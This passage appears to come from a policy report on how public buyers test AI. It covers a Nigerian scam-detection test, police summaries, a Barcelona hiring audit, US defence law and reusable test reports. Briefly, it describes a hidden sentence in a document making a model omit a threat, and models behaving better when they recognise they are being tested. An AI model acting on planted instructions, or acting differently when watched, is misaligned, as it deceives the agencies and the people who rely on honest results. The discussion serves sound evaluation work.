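A buyer choosing among these four models by how rarely they helped fraudsters would have picked Mistral Small, which was the worst at recognising genuine messages. Qwen had the opposite profile, but it was not a good choice either, because it identified none of the 58 scams when given no instructions.

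The Nigerian instructions did not help every model. With them, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged only four genuine messages but still missed about a quarter of the scams. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 32 genuine messages, six more than with the general instruction. That difference could be due to chance, but a buyer can't assume that adding local detail will fix the problem.

Uduimoh and colleagues argue that standard safety benchmarks could not have revealed these failures, because they contain no Nigerian bank messages. They are surely right, but they did not run those benchmarks on the six models, and they describe some of the models as safe based on reputation. The comparison between the two tasks is better evidence, because the same models took both tests under the same instructions. The models are also old and mostly small, so the error rates themselves are weak evidence about the products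 governments are buying now.

### What a test costing less than $2.50 leaves out

The researchers paid less than $2.50 for the models' 5,580 answers, or less than a twentieth of a cent per answer. They conclude that any Nigerian financial technology company could afford such a test.

The figure excludes nearly all the work. Someone had to write the messages and prompts. An expert in Nigerian financial cybersecurity reviewed every label, and the review led to 24 corrections. One person then marked all 2,880 responses to the fraud prompts, which would take 24 hours at 30 seconds each.

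A benefits agency would need far more labour, because a claim is longer than a text message and harder to judge. If an experienced officer needs 20 minutes to work out the right decision on an old claim, 1,000 claims would take about 333 hours, or nine weeks of one person's time. The agency would also have to test the finished claims software, whereas the researchers tested models directly.

The low fee does show that repeating a test can be cheap. Once people have agreed on the labels, a program can compare them with a model's answers in seconds, so an agency could rerun its 1,000 claims whenever the developer replaced Alder and pay little beyond the fees. Other buyers could use the same material, and the researchers have published their messages for that purpose. The main expense is expert time for the first test, which a central body could pay for once.

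Even nine weeks may be a small burden compared with the harm from wrong answers. Uduimoh and colleagues cite a British government algorithm that wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims over three years and led to about £4.4 million of unnecessary checks.

### The case for a pause in policing

For much public work, nobody can write an answer key as simple as "scam" or "safe". Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this undermines the rules that British police and other public services rely on. Those rules developed around narrow AI, tools built for a single task such as matching two photographs of a face. To build such a tool, a developer has to define a correct answer, collect labelled examples and count the errors, and this process produces much of the safety evidence.

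A police force can start using a general-purpose model by writing a prompt, without doing any of that work. The force may also have no agreed standard for judging the model's output. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Bias is also harder to count, because it may lie in word choice, such as calling one person "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour.

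The usual remedy is to have a person review the output. But an officer who receives a two-page summary of a 60-page child protection file can find an omission only by reading the file, in which case the summary saves no time. The officer also cannot rely on the model's own explanation of its summary.

Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them on particular policing tasks and have enough findings to show how they behave in those tasks. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient. Relins and Birks also want forces to use narrow tools where available. Their best argument for waiting is that a force will find it hard to give up a tool once its staff depend on it and its leaders have promised savings.

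An obvious objection to pausing operational deployment is that controlled use would produce the missing evidence. Relins and Birks themselves write that each deployment must "generate its own evidence, under operational conditions", which is hard to reconcile with a pause. They do answer a related objection, that procedural safeguards have always coped with uncertainty about AI. They say that with a narrow tool, the uncertainty at least comes with an error rate and a research literature.

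The two positions are closer than they look, because a force could test the model without operational deployment in the ordinary sense. It could run the model on closed cases, or on live cases without letting anyone act on the output. To find out whether review works, it could give officers summaries with facts deliberately removed and count how many omissions they noticed. These trials would supply much of the missing evidence, but the force would eventually need a small live trial to learn how officers' habits change after a year of relying on the tool.

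The argument about accuracy also goes too far. Relins and Birks are right that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even inside a product that looks narrow, but the product largely determines whether anyone can count the model's mistakes. The Nigerian researchers counted them easily because they had restricted the answers to three labels. Even when the model writes summaries, a tester can list ten facts that each summary must contain and count how many are missing.

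A force also does not have to check every summary to learn how often they contain mistakes. If officers read the full file for one case in 20, chosen at random, they can estimate the error rate with a twentieth of the effort. But they would miss mistakes in the other 19, and in child protection one of those could leave a child in danger. A pause is therefore much easier to defend in child protection than for drafting minutes. The line is harder to draw for the many documents in between, as Relins and Birks point out, because a supervisor may later rely on a routine incident summary to decide whether a case is urgent.

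### An employment service that couldn't see its supplier's tests

Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, runs a service that matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the whole process, using about 497,000 records of candidates paired with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Barcelona Activa depends on its supplier much as an agency that uses Alder does, although TalentClue is not a general-purpose model.

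The supplier did not give the agency or the auditors its matching logic, the weight it gave to different factors, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The auditors could still use the agency's own records to compare outcomes for women and men. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, the service shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. For full-time jobs, it shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men.

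Even if the supplier had reported the overall hiring figures truthfully, the agency would have learned nothing about these gaps. An old report could also have misled the agency, because the overall gap in shortlisting between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although nobody had documented a deliberate change to the system.

The auditors couldn't establish the cause. The platform might have ranked women lower, the agency's staff might have chosen differently, or the candidates might have had different qualifications, which the records did not include. The supplier's data would have helped to separate these explanations, but the agency was responsible for some of the missing information, since it kept no record of its staff's search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. A public body that wants to test its AI has to keep good records of how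 its staff use it.

### What testers can't see

A tester who has a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, retrain it to find abilities that its safeguards hide, and keep a copy to compare with later versions. A tester who has the training data can check whether the model has already seen the test questions. Public buyers rarely get the weights or the training data. They could have done the Nigerian test without either, and in Barcelona the supplier's test results would probably have been more useful than its code.

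Studying the model alone can also mislead. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) warn that testers can credit a model with abilities that belong to the software around it. They argue that whoever controls the whole system should have to assess it.

Even after a thorough test, other buyers may never see the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. Their own organisation, Eticas, which has an interest in more auditing, completed an audit in 2020 of a national system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks. The audit found that the system in practice detected poverty, but nobody has released the report. Amnesty International tried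 to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. None of these systems was a general-purpose model, but a government considering a similar system would have benefited from the findings.

Classified work makes sharing harder in both directions. Military analysts might discover that a sentence hidden in a document makes Alder leave out a threat. A hospital that uses Alder to summarise letters from outside would have a similar weakness, but the armed force may classify the discovery because it reveals how the analysts work. The developer might then never hear of the fault, and could not fix it for anyone. One compromise would be to reproduce the fault with harmless documents and share only those.

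A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it does in real use, which would make the developer's results too favourable. Developers have reported for more than a year that some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Invented scenarios and well-known benchmark questions are particularly easy to recognise as tests.

Buyers can run tests that a model is less likely to recognize as tests. An old benefit claim looks like a new one because it was a real claim, and a model that processes live cases in the background has even fewer clues that it is being tested. But buyers can't run their own tests of hacking or of attempts to escape human control, so they depend on others for the tests whose results are easiest to distort.

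### The legal basis for sharing tests

American law gives the Defense Department the clearest basis for using someone else's test. A provision in section 1533 of the 2026 defence act covers assessments by "Executive agencies other than the Department" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). This includes CAISI but not Britain's AI Security Institute, a private auditor or the developer. However, the team writing the department's assessment framework may add other elements.

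By 1 January 2027 the Secretary must also choose organisations within the department to lead on particular uses of AI, partly for their expertise and their ability to set assessment standards. A medical command, for instance, might be able to tell whether a test done at a veterans' hospital applied to a field hospital, which would be difficult for an office that knew only the model.

Section 6602 of the same act requires each intelligence agency to track the effectiveness, safety and fairness of the AI it buys or builds, according to Lawfare. If the agencies all follow the testing standards that the U.S. Congress ordered in section 6603, they should be able to compare their results.

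OMB has already instructed civilian agencies to reuse one another's assessments. But the Pentagon provision governs only what the Defense Department may accept. It doesn't require the Commerce Department to hand over a CAISI report, and it gives a state benefits agency no right to see one.

Two pending bills address parts of the problem. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act calls for "reuse of authorization artifacts", which would spare officials from repeating the security paperwork for each AI system. That could save months, but those documents deal mainly with security, so the next user would not learn from them how often the model is wrong. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports on a proposal from October to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Depending on what the companies had to report,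 military buyers could get some of the information that the FactSheets lacked.

### What a reusable report would contain

The contents that section 1533 prescribes for the Pentagon's framework are a starting point for a shared report. For another agency to rely on a test, the report would also need to include:

- the exact version of the model, the date, and the instructions, tools and filters around it
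- the number of test cases, where they came from, and enough examples for readers to compare them with their own
- who marked the answers, by what standard, and how often the markers disagreed
- the results for each relevant group or type of case, with the numbers behind every percentage
- the failures, including those that the supplier has since fixed
- what the testers could not examine, and who paid them
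- the changes that would make the results out of date

Results by type of case matter because agencies handle different mixes of work. Take the earlier example in which an agency's claims software got 3% of 1,000 claims wrong, but 10% of the 40 that involved irregular earnings. Its error rate on the other 960 claims was 2.7%. A second agency serves a region with many seasonal workers, where 30% of claims involve irregular earnings. Its expected error rate is

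0.7 × 2.7% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 4.9%

An official at the second agency who saw only the overall figure would expect three errors in every 100 claims and get about five. With the full results, the official could quickly correct that estimate, though the 10% figure comes from only 40 claims. The calculation assumes that both agencies apply the same rules, which a short test on local claims could check.

Bad results are usually easier to reuse than good ones. If the first agency finds that the software misreads a common type of payslip, every other agency that receives those payslips has a reason to check for the same fault. If the agency finds no such problem, the others learn less, because their payslips may look different.

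Sharing a report can also make later tests less reliable if the agency publishes all its test cases, because they may end up in the next model's training data. The agency could instead publish a few dozen examples with personal details removed, and share the rest with other public bodies that agree not to pass them to suppliers.
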